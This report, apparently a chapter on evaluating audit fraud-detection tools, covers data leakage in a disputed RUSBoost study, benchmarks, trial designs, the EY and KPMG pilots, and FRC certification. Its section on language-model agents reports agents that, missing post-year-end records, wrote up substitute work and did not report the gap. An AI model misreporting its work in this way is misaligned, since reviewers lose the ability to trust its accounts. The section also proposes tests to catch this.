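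They reported 16 hits for RUSBoost, against 9 for a logistic regression based on the F-score's approach. On NDCG, which rewards hits near the top of the list, RUSBoost scored 0.049 and the logistic regression 0.028. The researchers' summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog prints two unlabelled figures, 0.167 and 0.479, beneath the logistic regression's AUC and NDCG. They look like p-values. If so, RUSBoost's advantage was not statistically significant on either measure, even before anyone found a problem.

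Bao and colleagues wrote that serial fraud, meaning one fraud that runs for several years, might lead a flexible model to recognise the fraudulent company instead of the fraud. The average case in their sample lasted two years, and some lasted four or more. When a case ran through both the training and test periods, they therefore relabelled its training years as honest. This adds some wrong labels, but it stops the model from learning a case it will later be tested on.

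Their program matched cases by an identifier, and Walker found that 17 of the 413 cases had two identifiers. One was Delphi Corporation, whose AAER covered 2000 to 2004. The row for 2002 was missing because the database had no figure for long-term debt issued that year, and the dataset gave Delphi one identifier before the gap and another after it. The program treated these as separate frauds, so the 2000 and 2001 rows kept their fraud labels in the training data while the model scored 2003 and 2004. Delphi accounted for two of the hits, and Walker reports that the model would have missed both if the identifier had stayed the same. The SEC didn't issue its release on Delphi until 2006.

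Ten of the 16 hits came from the 17 cases. Walker restored only the original identifiers and reran the program. In his dissertation, he also lengthened the gap.

| Test year | Hits as published | Original identifiers | Four-year gap | Four-year gap and original identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2004 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2005 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2006 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2007 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
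| 2008 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The paper had reported a precision of 2.63% for the older model, so RUSBoost no longer had an advantage. The two columns with a longer gap are weaker evidence against RUSBoost in particular, because a longer gap removes training data as well as hindsight, and Walker didn't run the older model with the same gap in that comparison. He concludes that the older model would have done better than RUSBoost, but its hits might have fallen too.

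Before publishing, Walker asked the researchers about the identifiers. They answered that years of the same fraud counted as serial only if they were consecutive in the sample, a condition the paper had not mentioned. In *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that the issue altered their inferences. They argued that Walker should have retuned the number of trees after changing the training data, and they got 10 hits when they did so themselves. They also pointed to other test periods and suggested that relying on the SEC's identifier alone could be wrong, because an event might reveal the early years of a fraud before the SEC acts.

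Walker (2021), in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, replied that 10 hits were practically the same as his 9 and far from 16. In the researchers' own new table, RUSBoost's NDCG was 0.0237, below the older model's 0.0273. Extending the test to 2014 added three hits for each model.

The argument about early revelation doesn't fit what happened to the data, although it has some merit because newspapers and short sellers often expose a fraud years before an AAER. Gow points out that there is no reason for a missing database entry to coincide with a fraud's exposure. And if Delphi's fraud had already been public when the model scored its 2003 accounts, an auditor would not have needed a model to find it.

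In 2022 the researchers published an erratum attributing the overstatement to a coding error, which had left the fraud labels for about a tenth of the frauds spanning both periods in the training data. The corrected AUC was 0.7228, almost the same as the original 0.725. The corrected NDCG was 0.0237, less than half the original and below the older model's. RUSBoost had 10 hits, compared with 8 for the older model. The erratum gave more weight to 2003 to 2005, when RUSBoost did better. The data repository of Bao, Ke and colleagues now uses the original identifier to handle serial fraud.

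Walker replied in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article* that the fault lay in the dataset, not the program, that nobody had explained how it arose, and that the journal should investigate possible research misconduct. He also counted 8 hits for each model, rather than 10 for one and 8 for the other.

Gow argued that the journal should retract the paper and publish a corrected version, because readers of the paper and its erratum could easily miss that the central result no longer held. He reproduced the split identifiers almost exactly in about 14 lines of code, found it hard to see how they could have arisen by accident, and thought the researchers should explain them. He also suspected that such problems are common in accounting research, which would weaken the case for singling out one paper.

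The journal sent Walker its report in June 2023 but did not publish it. According to Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, two reviewers judged that misconduct had not been definitively established, and the senior editors agreed and closed the case. Klein calls the report a disgrace because it doesn't examine how the error came about. He is not neutral, since he is the chief editor of the journal that published Walker's criticisms.

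Both sides now accept that some frauds were in both the training and test data, and that this inflated the published results. They agree that, after correction, RUSBoost has the higher AUC and the lower NDCG for 2003 to 2008. They still disagree about the cause, the exact number of hits, the best test period and whether the paper's conclusion still holds.

None of the counts is large enough to decide which model is better. The last section showed this for 10 hits against 8, and the original 16 against 9 was also less decisive than it looked. If RUSBoost had found all 9 of the older model's hits and 7 more, a gap that large would appear between two equally good models less than 2% of the time. If the two models had no hits in common, the figure would be about 23%. Several hits were the same fraud in consecutive years, which weakens the evidence further.

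*Prediction* reruns the test using each fraud label only after its AAER was published. Every AAER in the data came out after the last year it covered, so a fraud still running in the test year can't have a label in training. This removes the serial fraud problem without any relabelling. RUSBoost had an average AUC of 0.705 and NDCG of 0.029, compared with 0.666 and 0.011 for AdaBoost, the method it builds on. RUSBoost found no frauds in the top 1% for 2007. The chapter left logistic regression out of the final test after it did poorly in cross-validation, so the rerun doesn't settle the original comparison between RUSBoost and logistic regression.

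### Other ways for the answers to reach the model

When a company restates its results, a database may replace the original figures with corrected ones that were not available when the accounts were first published. Suppose the pump maker removes $3 million of false sales from its 2015 accounts in 2018. A developer who downloads the data in 2026 may then train and test a model on corrected figures that are still labelled as fraudulent. This can make the model look worse, because the false sales are gone, or better, because the correction itself can reveal which companies restated. For example, restated companies may be the only ones whose revised figure for last year doesn't match this year's opening balance. The developer should use the accounts as first published, with their publication dates.

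Some inputs exist only because somebody found the fraud. An audit firm's files might record the hours its forensic specialists spent on each client, which would predict fraud very well because the firm calls in specialists after it becomes suspicious. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software that checks for such faults, calls this target leakage and distinguishes it from near-duplicates, which make a test case easy without directly revealing the outcome. Near-duplicates would include a company's original and amended annual reports, or almost identical accounts published by a parent company and its subsidiary.

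Leaks can also come from preparing the data before splitting it. A developer might rescale each company's growth by the industry average for 1991 to 2014, so the 2003 figures depend on data from as late as 2014. Or she might use the whole dataset to pick the 20 inputs most closely related to fraud before setting aside the test years, so the choice of inputs depends partly on the frauds the model will be tested on.

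Mishra's ERP-RiskBench, the 2026 benchmark of purchasing and payment records, measures two of these effects. Its stricter design keeps all the records of one supplier or purchase order in the same group and sets aside the latest 20% of records. Mishra compares models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect ones. On real purchasing records, random splits raised the score by 0.08 to 0.12. The best model scored 0.65 under the stricter design, so it would have scored roughly 0.73 to 0.77 with a random split. A split purely by date gave the lowest scores.

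The second experiment used the card-payment data. To make up for the shortage of frauds, developers often create artificial ones by blending pairs of real ones. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, some artificial frauds in the training set are blends of real frauds in the test set. Mishra found that this mistake alone raised the area under the precision-recall curve by more than 0.15, from about 0.59.

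The benchmark also tests models under changed conditions. When Mishra added types of fraud absent from training, the best model's score fell by about 0.09. With simulated changes in prices, suppliers and processing times, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.67 on the ordinary synthetic data.

The direction of these results is credible, but their exact sizes are less so, partly because the labels and inputs overlap in the real purchasing records. The paper's significance tests also can't be right as described. They compare models over five groups of data, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, yet the paper reports several values of 0.008.

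### Tuning on the test results

A developer can follow every rule about dates and still spoil the test by running it repeatedly and reporting the best result. Suppose she tries 14 equally good settings that would each average 9 hits, with a standard deviation of about 3 due to chance. If the results were independent, the best of the 14 would show about 14 hits. In practice, different settings of one model find many of the same frauds, so the gain from luck is smaller, but it still inflates the result she reports.

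Bao and colleagues' repository lists 14 candidate numbers of trees, from 100 to 3,000, and describes choosing among them by AUC in 2001. This is the right kind of procedure because it doesn't use the test years. Gow is concerned that the published model used 3,000 trees, while Walker's later check of the validation data pointed to 1,000 and Gow's own check pointed to 900. He argues that researchers must fix such settings before looking at test performance.

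Choosing the test period after seeing the results has the same effect. In the published figures, 14 of RUSBoost's 16 hits fell in 2003 to 2005. There may be good reasons to prefer those years, such as more complete enforcement, and a 2015 draft of the paper used the same years. But unless the researchers commit to the period in advance, a reader can't tell whether they chose it for such reasons or because it improved the results.

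The simplest protection is for someone other than the developer to keep the test labels. The developer hands over a frozen model, the label holder runs it once, and both keep the result, whatever it is. If the model fails and the developer changes it, the next test needs new cases.

### Language models that have read about the frauds

The developer of a conventional model decides which years go into the training data, but a language model has already been trained on text that probably includes news reports, court filings and books about famous frauds. If an auditor gives such a model Enron's accounts for 2000 and it answers "fraud", she can't tell whether it analysed the figures or matched the name to the later scandal. Splitting the test data by date doesn't help, because the model's original training text probably already included the outcomes of those cases.

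The Japanese benchmark is exposed to this problem, and so is AuditFraudBench, because the models may have read the SEC's releases.

Testing only on accounts published after the model's training ended would ensure that it wasn't trained on them, but would be slow. If a model's training data stops in January 2026, the first full set of annual accounts that can't be in it is for 2025. At the median delay of 3.7 years, half the AAERs for frauds that ended in December 2025 would not yet have been issued by September 2029, and by then auditors would be using much newer models.

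A tester can get a partial answer sooner by running the model on each report twice, once as published and once disguised. To disguise a report, she removes the names of people, places and products and multiplies every amount by the same random number, which leaves the ratios unchanged. If recall drops sharply on the disguised reports, the model was probably relying on what it had read about the companies, although the disguise may also have removed some useful information. She can check whether the disguise works by asking the model to name the company from the disguised version.

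Private records are a better source of test cases than public ones. A language model's training data is unlikely to include the ledger of an unlisted company, and it can't include a false invoice that the tester invented after the model was trained. The usual limits of planted errors still apply.

If the tool is an agent with internet access, the tester also has to block searches or limit them to pages that existed on the prediction date. Otherwise the agent can look up what happened to the company.

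### Questions to put to a vendor

Walker could find the duplicated cases because the researchers had shared their data and program, which Gow credits largely to the journal's policy. A buyer who sees only a sales presentation can't check for duplicates herself, so she has to ask for the details.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| On what date could you have known each training label? | A date for every case, and a reason for the length of the gap |
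| Which years, companies, industries and countries were in the test but not in training? | Separate results for each, with the number of known frauds |
| How do you recognise one fraud that spans several years or many entries? | One identifier per scheme, and results with every overlapping case removed |
| Are these the accounts as first published? | The source and publication date of the figures |
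| What did you calculate before splitting the data? | Nothing that depends on the test cases, including averages, choice of inputs and artificial frauds |
| How many versions did you try, and who held the test labels? | A dated log, and a test that somebody else ran once on a frozen model |
| When did you choose the test period? | Before seeing any results, with figures for every year |
| How did a simple method do on the same test? | Hits for both methods at the same review budget, and how many they share |
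| If the tool uses a language model, when did its training data end, and could it search the internet? | Results on disguised reports and on private records |
| Can we run the test again ourselves? | The frozen model, the program and enough data to reproduce the figures, or a trial on the buyer's own past audits |

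## Trying the tool in live audits

Even when a detector has passed its tests on past data, an auditor still has to review the items it flags, question the client and decide whether to believe the answers. Suppose the pump maker's ledger contains 10 false invoices, and the detector flags 50 invoices, including 8 of the false ones. Most of the flags turn out to be innocent, so the auditor comes to expect that and accepts forged delivery notes for 3 of the 8. She has also stopped drawing her usual sample, because the detector checks every invoice, so nobody looks at the 2 it missed. She finds 5 false invoices. If her old methods would have found 4, the tool has helped her find one more, whereas the test on past data suggested four more.

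### Auditors who dismiss the tool or trust it too far

Auditors may discount good advice because it comes from a computer. Commerford and colleagues tested this in *Man versus machine* (2022), one of the experiments cited in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026). They gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's complex estimate, a figure that depends on many assumptions about the future. Some auditors learned that the evidence came from their firm's AI system, and others that it came from a human specialist. Those who thought it came from the AI system proposed smaller corrections to the estimate, particularly when the client had used fairly objective inputs.

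*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to detect lies with help from an AI adviser. When participants disagreed with the adviser, they switched to its answer about 21% of the time. Participants who knew nothing about the adviser's quality followed good and bad advisers equally often. When the researchers disclosed the quality, participants relied less on the weaker advisers but no more on the best one. The participants weren't auditors, but the results suggest that a firm should tell its teams how often a tool misses each type of error, and that this disclosure will reduce misplaced trust more than it will increase reliance on a good tool.

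Too much trust in the tool is hard to observe, because when an auditor skips a test after a clean result, nobody learns what the test would have found. A trial can reveal it by including errors the tool is known to miss. If teams with the tool find fewer of these errors than teams without it, they are relying on the tool and checking less themselves.

Auditors may also have good reasons to put in less effort. Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger (2025), in *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process*, model a manager who decides whether to commit fraud and an auditor who decides how much effort to put in after an AI tool has rated the company's controls. With the tool, the auditor puts in less effort and the manager commits fraud less often. In an invented example, 10% of managers commit fraud without the tool and auditors miss 30% of the frauds, so 3% of audits end with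 an undetected fraud. With the tool, 8% might commit fraud and auditors might miss 37.5% of the frauds, so the share of audits with an undetected fraud would still be 3%.

The paper's abstract states that the chance of detecting actual fraud stays the same, but its introduction explains that this chance falls and only the overall share of undetected fraud stays the same. The model is preliminary, and nobody has tested its predictions on real audits. Still, it gives a reason to be careful with short trials, because a trial can't measure deterrence if managers don't know about the tool.

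### Comparing trial designs

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tool beside a normal audit | Where the two disagree, how many false alarms there are, and the cost | What a team would do with the flags, or what both sides miss |
| Plant errors unknown to the team | How many planted errors the team finds and corrects | How it would do on schemes nobody thought to plant |
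| Replay past audits that failed | Whether the tool flags real frauds that auditors missed | How it would do on frauds that are still hidden |
| Introduce the tool office by office | How results change under ordinary working conditions | Whether the tool caused the change, if better offices go first |
| Assign the tool at random | The average effect of giving teams the tool | Its effect on rare outcomes, without thousands of audits |

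Running the tool beside a normal audit is the safest design, because the client gets a full audit whatever the tool does. If the normal team and the team using the tool don't see each other's results, the overlap in their findings also gives a rough estimate of how many misstatements both missed. Suppose the normal team finds 12 misstatements and the tool team finds 15, with 9 in common. The normal team found 9 of the tool team's 15, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all misstatements, there were 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total. The two teams found 18 between them, so both missed about 2. This estimate is too low if the same trick fools both teams, as the friendly distributor's trick could.

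A tester needs the client's consent to plant errors in a live audit. She adds false invoices and supporting documents to the copy of the records that the team receives, keeps a sealed list of them, and reveals it before anyone signs the opinion. This is the most direct way to find out whether auditors follow up a flag until the error is corrected. The test becomes less realistic once the team starts asking questions, because the client's staff will either know that the invoice is planted or be puzzled by it, and will not behave like a manager who is hiding a fraud.

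In a replay, the tester runs the tool on the ledger as it stood when the auditor signed the opinion. She should mix failed audits with sound ones, because a tool that flags every company will flag all the failures. Fresh auditors then review the flags without being told which audits failed, although they may recognise a famous case. A flag in a replay doesn't prove that the tool would have prevented the failure, because the original team may have noticed the flagged invoice and accepted the finance director's explanation.

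If a firm introduces the tool in some offices before others, it can compare how results change in each group. Suppose the average number of corrected misstatements per audit rises from 4.0 to 5.0 in the early offices and from 4.0 to 4.4 in the others. The tool's estimated effect is 0.6 more corrected misstatements per audit, because the rise of 0.4 in the other offices probably reflects something that affected every office, such as stricter inspectors. The estimate is wrong if the early offices were improving faster anyway, for instance because they volunteered and had the keenest partners. A firm can avoid this by choosing the order at random.

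Random assignment deals with the same problem, since chance alone decides who gets the tool. Assigning whole teams or offices is better than assigning single audits, because staff who use the tool on one client may apply what they learn to the next. The main difficulty is that serious failures are rare. If 3% of accounts later need a serious restatement and the tool would cut this to 2%, a trial needs about 3,800 audits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial using planted errors would need about 170 in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share found, or somewhat more if several errors are in the same audit. No audit firm appears to have published a randomised trial of a fraud-detection tool in live audits.

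### EY's fraud-detection trial

EY's UK firm ran one of the few live trials aimed directly at fraud. In 2023 it tried a machine-learning system on some of its audit clients, and the system detected suspicious activity at two of the first 10. Both clients later confirmed fraud, according to The Irish Times' *Successful use of artificial intelligence tools to find audit frauds, EY claims* (2023). EY had trained the system on many fraud schemes, taken from public information and its own past cases. The system looked for fraudulent transactions and for the transactions people typically use to cover them up.

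The confirmations make this better evidence than a high score on old enforcement cases. But EY declined to describe the software or the frauds, so outsiders can't tell whether the frauds were material or whether the normal audit would have found them anyway. They also don't know how EY chose the 10 clients or whether the system missed fraud at any of the other eight. Even if EY had picked the clients at random, finding fraud at two of 10 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

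Simon Stephens, Deloitte's UK head of AI for audit, objected that each fraud is slightly different and that people design frauds to get around safeguards. KPMG's UK firm raised a similar doubt about training on known cases. EY said its system caught the two frauds because its training data contained similar patterns, so the results don't answer this objection.

EY doesn't appear to have published any results for later clients. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the firm says it developed and tested the agents it introduced in 2026 in line with its nine principles of responsible AI, but it gives no detection figures.

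### Field studies of audit quality

Researchers outside the firms can rarely see which audits used which tool, so they have looked for signs of AI use in staff records. Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, used more than 407,000 résumés to find when each of 648 US audit offices first hired somebody with AI skills between 2011 and 2019. They then compared those offices' clients with the clients of offices that had no such staff.

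One of their measures was the accuracy of going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. They counted an error if a company got a warning but didn't go bankrupt within 12 months, or went bankrupt without a warning. Errors affected 1.8% of the 18,097 client-years. The rate was 0.6 percentage points lower at offices with AI staff, a difference equal to a third of the overall rate but significant only at the 10% level.

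The whole improvement came from fewer false warnings, with no change in missed bankruptcies. Auditors who had merely become more reluctant to issue warnings would also have given fewer false ones. They would probably have missed more bankruptcies too, but bankruptcies without a warning are rare, so a small increase would be hard to detect. A company can also deserve a warning and still survive.

The results on restatements are more relevant to a fraud tool, and they are mixed. Offices with AI staff had no fewer restatements overall. Serious restatements, in which a company tells investors not to rely on its earlier accounts, were 1.2 percentage points less common, a fall of about 35%. Less serious ones were 1.9 points more common, but not significantly so in statistical terms. Restatements involving an SEC investigation fell by 1.0 point, which the paper describes as an improvement of about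 125%. That estimate can't be taken literally, because no rate can fall by more than 100%.

Law and Shen took their method of identifying AI employees from Fedyk and colleagues (2022), who studied the 36 largest US audit firms and more than 310,000 employee profiles. When a firm's share of AI staff rose by one standard deviation over three years, the likelihood of a restatement fell by 5.0% and that of a material restatement by 1.4%. These are probably percentage points, compared with average rates of about 14% and 3%. A standard deviation was only about 7 extra AI employees per 10,000 staff, so it would be surprising if so few people had prevented more than a third of restatements by themselves. The result barely changed when Fedyk and colleagues accounted for the hiring of software engineers and data analysts, so general investment in technical staff doesn't seem to explain it.

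The two studies disagree about whether the effect of AI hiring appears at the local office or across the whole firm. Fedyk and colleagues found that hiring at the local office made almost no difference after accounting for firm-wide hiring. Law and Shen's results depend on differences between offices, and the 11 audit partners they interviewed said that firms develop AI tools centrally but local offices often decide whether to use them. If Fedyk and colleagues are right, a local AI hire may be a sign of something else, such as a growing office with a large budget.

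Both studies could be biased because better auditors may adopt AI first. Law and Shen compared each office with itself over time, and did the same with each client for going-concern opinions. This removes the effect of differences that never change, but not the effect of a new managing partner who hires AI specialists and also insists on more careful work. They tried to address this by using the local supply of IT graduates, which should affect whether an office can hire AI staff but not its other decisions. However, they applied this check to the number of auditors an office employs, not to the quality of its audits. Restatements also leave out errors that no one has discovered.

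The data in both studies end in 2019, before language-model agents existed. More recent figures come mainly from the firms. EY's US firm expects inspectors to find that less than 10% of its audits fell short of US standards in the 2025 inspections, down from 28% in its latest published report, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains*. This would be its biggest improvement ever (Cohn, 2026, *EY reports improved audit quality*). But EY also spent several years standardising how its teams work and gave difficult accounting questions to central specialists, so a before-and-after comparison of the firm can't separate the effect of AI from that of those changes.

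### Why language-model agents need their own tests

Suppose the audit manager gives an agent a blank workpaper, the document in which auditors record what they checked and concluded, for testing the pump maker's sales. The agent might work as follows:

1. Read the audit plan and list the client's files.
2. Open each selected invoice and copy out the customer, date and amount.
3. Search the shipping log and the bank statements for matching entries.
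4. Compare the figures and note any differences.
5. Fill in the workpaper and draft a conclusion.

At each step, the language model writes an instruction, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. KPMG's audit platform works roughly like this, according to Microsoft, which supplies software for it. One service extracts details from documents, another searches the firm's data for passages to give the model, and its agents use language models from more than one company.

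In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 45 workpapers for six invented companies, each with about 179 files. They graded each workpaper on about ten points, using reference answers from licensed auditors, and passed it only if it met every point that applied. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Workpapers passed | Average share of points met | Cost per attempt | Minutes per attempt |
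|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 96% | $3.30 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 95% | $6.49 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 89% | $0.91 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 91% | $2.96 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 88% | $1.80 | 19 |

Auditors estimated that the same workpapers would take a person between two and twelve hours, so the tool could save a lot of time. But Opus 5.5 makes errors in nearly a third of its workpapers, and because a reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones, she has to check them all. Huang and colleagues also found the agents' notes long-winded and hard to follow.

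An ordinary detector with fixed settings gives a ledger the same scores every time, but an agent's answers can vary between runs. Huang and colleagues ran each model eight times on every workpaper. Opus 5.5 passed all eight runs on 20 of the 45 workpapers. If every run had an independent 69% chance of passing, it would have done so on only about two, so it must be much more reliable on some workpapers than on others. A firm should therefore run each test case several times to find out which kinds of work the agent does unreliably, since an average pass rate would not show this.

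Variation can also be large in other financial work. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) reports on agents that built prediction models and could stake money on them. In all but one of the experiments, returns varied by more than 10 percentage points among Claude Opus agents with identical prompts. Half of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything. An audit agent could similarly stop before doing the test, so the firm also has to check that every planned step took place.

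Language models also invent content. In June 2026, an investigation found flaws in a large portion of the references in a KPMG report on AI agents (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*). Invented content may be harder to spot in an audit. Huang and colleagues describe agents that had to examine transactions from after the year-end but had no records for that period. The agents wrote up work on transactions from the year itself instead of leaving the item open. A tester can measure this by removing a necessary document from some cases and counting how often the agent reports that it couldn't do the work.

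Agents also accepted weak evidence. Some checked what customers owed against a list of receipts prepared by the client, which a dishonest manager could falsify, when they should have used the bank statement.

Suppliers update their language models often, and an update can change how an agent behaves even if the audit firm changes nothing. A newer model isn't always better at a given job, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show. The two may also fail on different workpapers. The audit firm has to repeat its tests after each update, and a year-long trial may be out of date before it ends unless the firm can keep using the same version of the model.

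Having another agent check the work helps, but not enough to replace human review. When Opus 5.5 reviewed and corrected a set of completed workpapers, the share that passed rose from 29% to 62%, but some workpapers got worse.

Like other synthetic data, the benchmark's records are tidier than many real ones, which probably raises the agents' scores. The benchmark also tests agents on routine work that junior staff do and doesn't measure how well they find concealed fraud. The audit company Modus Audit, where several of the researchers work, supported the study.

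### KPMG's pilot

News reports in November 2026 described KPMG's British trial, in which more than 100 agents worked across every phase of an audit. The client was an unnamed member of the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London. The agents ran alongside the normal audit, and KPMG didn't use their work to sign off the accounts, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*.

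*KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants built in four months and operated. The staff set the agents' objectives, gave them information about the company and its previous audits, and reviewed their work. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented what they did, proposed next steps and drafted findings.

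KPMG's UK head of audit, Cath Burnet, said that the agents' work agreed with the normal audit "in most cases" and that they processed large datasets much faster than people (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG AI audit pilot nearly matches human accountants*). She also said that they went deeper in some areas and sometimes asked better questions than the firm's accountants. At one point, an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents, and an auditor had to step in. Burnet said the trial had reinforced her view that people remain essential.

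KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits before it considers wider use. Burnet cautioned that few companies have clean enough data for agents on this scale. According to Kobie, she also thinks the technology can't yet handle thousands of audits. PwC has also run agents through whole audits in parallel with its staff, but neither firm has published detailed results.

The pilot is good evidence that agents can complete every phase of one real audit when experienced staff direct them, but much weaker evidence that they do the work well. KPMG hasn't said how many procedures it compared, how often the agents and the human team disagreed, or who was right when they did. Agreement also doesn't prove that either was correct, and the agents had information from previous audits, which may have led them to the same conclusions as the human team.

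KPMG also built the system, ran it and judged the results. For a fairer comparison, the firm could give outside auditors a mixed list of questions from both sides and ask them to rate each one without knowing where it came from.

Nobody has reported any fraud at the company. If Dyck and colleagues' estimate for large US companies applied here, there would be about a 90% chance that it had no fraud for either side to find. Even with 20 more companies, there would be a 12% chance that none of them had a fraud, and both sides might miss any fraud that did exist.

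KPMG could learn much more from those 20 audits by planting errors in them. Three in each would provide 60 known cases, and if the agents caught every one, that would support a miss rate below 5%, assuming the cases were independent. Some of the errors should involve forged documents, since the agents in Huang and colleagues' tests sometimes accepted the client's records too readily. The firm should also publish the hours its staff spent directing and correcting the agents. If two partners and a director have to supervise every audit this closely, the agents may save very little.

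## Approving the tool, monitoring it and answering for its use

After a trial, someone at the audit firm has to decide whether teams may use the tool on their clients, an internal approval called certification. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, is the most detailed public account of this process. It examines how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC approve the software they use to assess risk and gather evidence. The firms described their procedures in the second quarter of 2024, so some have probably changed since. The FRC offers its findings as examples to consider, so a firm that works differently isn't breaking a rule.

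### From proposal to approval

Almost anyone in the six firms' audit practices can propose a tool, but every firm requires a business case before it builds or buys one. The business case describes what the tool should do and how auditors will use it, so it makes sense to state there how many misstatements the tool may miss. Most firms keep a list of existing tools, which staff should check first, and two hold events where staff suggest new uses.

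The next stage is design or selection. The firms generally preferred tools from their global networks, and most would rather build a missing tool than buy it. Staff who write the firm's audit methods normally join the design early. One firm mentioned running pilots with several vendors before choosing, which lets it compare the products on the same ledgers.

All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected output or by reading its code. These checks suit a program that recalculates interest, because each loan has one right answer. But an anomaly detector can run as its programmer intended and still rank most false entries too low. To certify a detector, a firm also needs to test it on entries known to be false and limit how many it may miss. The firms acknowledged that their procedures might not cover the added risks of AI and were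 planning changes. The FRC urged them to make the changes as soon as possible, because auditors were already using AI tools.

Most firms put every centrally approved tool through the same procedure, whatever its risk. This is hard to justify when one tool only suggests questions and another replaces a test. Only two firms wrote a tool's limitations into the approval document, while the others left them to training material. Some older tools had never gone through formal certification. Some firms also exempted tools that only a few teams use and left those teams to assess the tools themselves. The FRC found assessment forms that were worded as if completing them were optional.

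Some firms pilot tools on lower-risk audits. This limits the harm if a tool fails, but the results come from simpler companies, so they are weak evidence of how the tool would perform on the audit of a large listed group.

### Measuring the effect on audit quality

Once a tool was in use, the firms mostly counted how many teams used it, typically to manage licences. They did this only for the more popular tools. One firm compared usage with targets, which a tool could meet even if no team ever found a misstatement with it. None of the firms formally measured whether its tools improved audits, and the FRC encouraged them to start.

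A firm could begin with records its teams already produce. Suppose its auditors find 400 misstatements in a year in accounts that the tool scored. They find 240 by following up the tool's flags and 160 through other tests, after the tool had scored those items low. The tool's recall on known misstatements is 240 / 400 = 60%. Its true recall is probably lower, because the 400 don't include misstatements that nobody found.

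This measure works only while teams keep doing the other tests. If they cut back and those tests find 40 misstatements instead of 160, measured recall rises to 240 / 280 = 86%, although the tool hasn't improved. A firm that reduces its usual testing because measured recall is high will therefore push the figure higher. To prevent this, it should keep a random set of audits on which teams do all the usual tests.

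### Tools from vendors who won't disclose how they work

According to the FRC, smaller audit firms are more likely to buy their tools from vendors, and a vendor may refuse to disclose its training data or model design. All six large firms considered vendors' controls, data security and confidentiality. Those checks can show that a vendor will protect the client's ledger, but not that its tool can detect false entries in it.

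The FRC issued *AI in audit* (2025), its guidance on documentation, on the same day as its review. In it, the FRC accepts that a buyer may not be able to get a tool's full development history, but still expects the buyer to know which versions the vendor supports, how and when the vendor will update them, and how the buyer ensured that any use of data for training was lawful. The buyer may rely on an independent assurance opinion to confirm that the tool works as intended.

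A firm can also test a tool without knowing how it works, by planting errors in ledgers from its own past audits. The test cases should be private, in case the vendor trained the tool on well-known public frauds. The contract should give the firm notice of each update, access to the old version for long enough to compare the two, and help investigating any error or fraud the tool misses.

A small firm may struggle to assemble enough cases, since even showing that a tool misses no more than 10% of errors requires testing it on 29 known errors and having it catch them all. Several small firms could pool their test ledgers if their clients agreed.

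A client might also withdraw permission for its data after a developer has trained a model on it, a possibility that one firm raised with the FRC. Developers can't remove the data's influence from some models, and the FRC regards this as mainly a matter for the firms' lawyers. Data that a firm uses only for testing causes less trouble, because the firm can delete it without retraining the model.

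### When to test again

The six firms usually recertified a tool when it changed, but they generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice that a change required a new test. Two firms asked these people to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed. One recertified every tool at least once every three years.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), its newer guidance on tools built on language models, suggests recertifying a tool after a material update, a move to a different use, performance problems, a change in standards or the passage of time. The table lists tests for a fraud detector based on the main triggers.

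| Trigger | Why the old results may no longer apply | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the model or another component | The new version may miss cases the old one caught | Both versions on the same known cases |
| New industry or country | Normal entries look different there | Known cases from that industry or country |
| New accounting system | New account codes can make ordinary entries look rare | A ledger from the new system with planted errors |
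| Shift in scores | The data or the tool may have changed | The data first, then a fixed reference ledger |
| Fraud the tool missed | The tool may miss the whole type | Variations on the missed entry |
| New use | Evidence for one use may be too weak for another | The measure that suits the new use |

To measure a shift in scores, a firm can use the population stability index, which lenders use to monitor credit scores. It compares the share of entries in each band of scores at two dates:

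index = sum over bands of (share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)

Suppose that last year 90% of the pump maker's entries had low scores, 9% medium and 1% high, and that this year the shares are 80%, 16% and 4%. The population stability index is 0.012 + 0.040 + 0.042 = 0.09. Lenders usually treat an index below 0.1 as a minor change, but the share of high-scoring entries has quadrupled. Auditors spend most of their review time on the top band, so they should monitor it separately.

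Counting flags cannot reveal a fault in a detector that always flags the top 1% of a ledger, because the detector will flag 1% even if it is broken. A firm can check such a tool by keeping a reference ledger with planted errors and rerunning the tool on it after every update.

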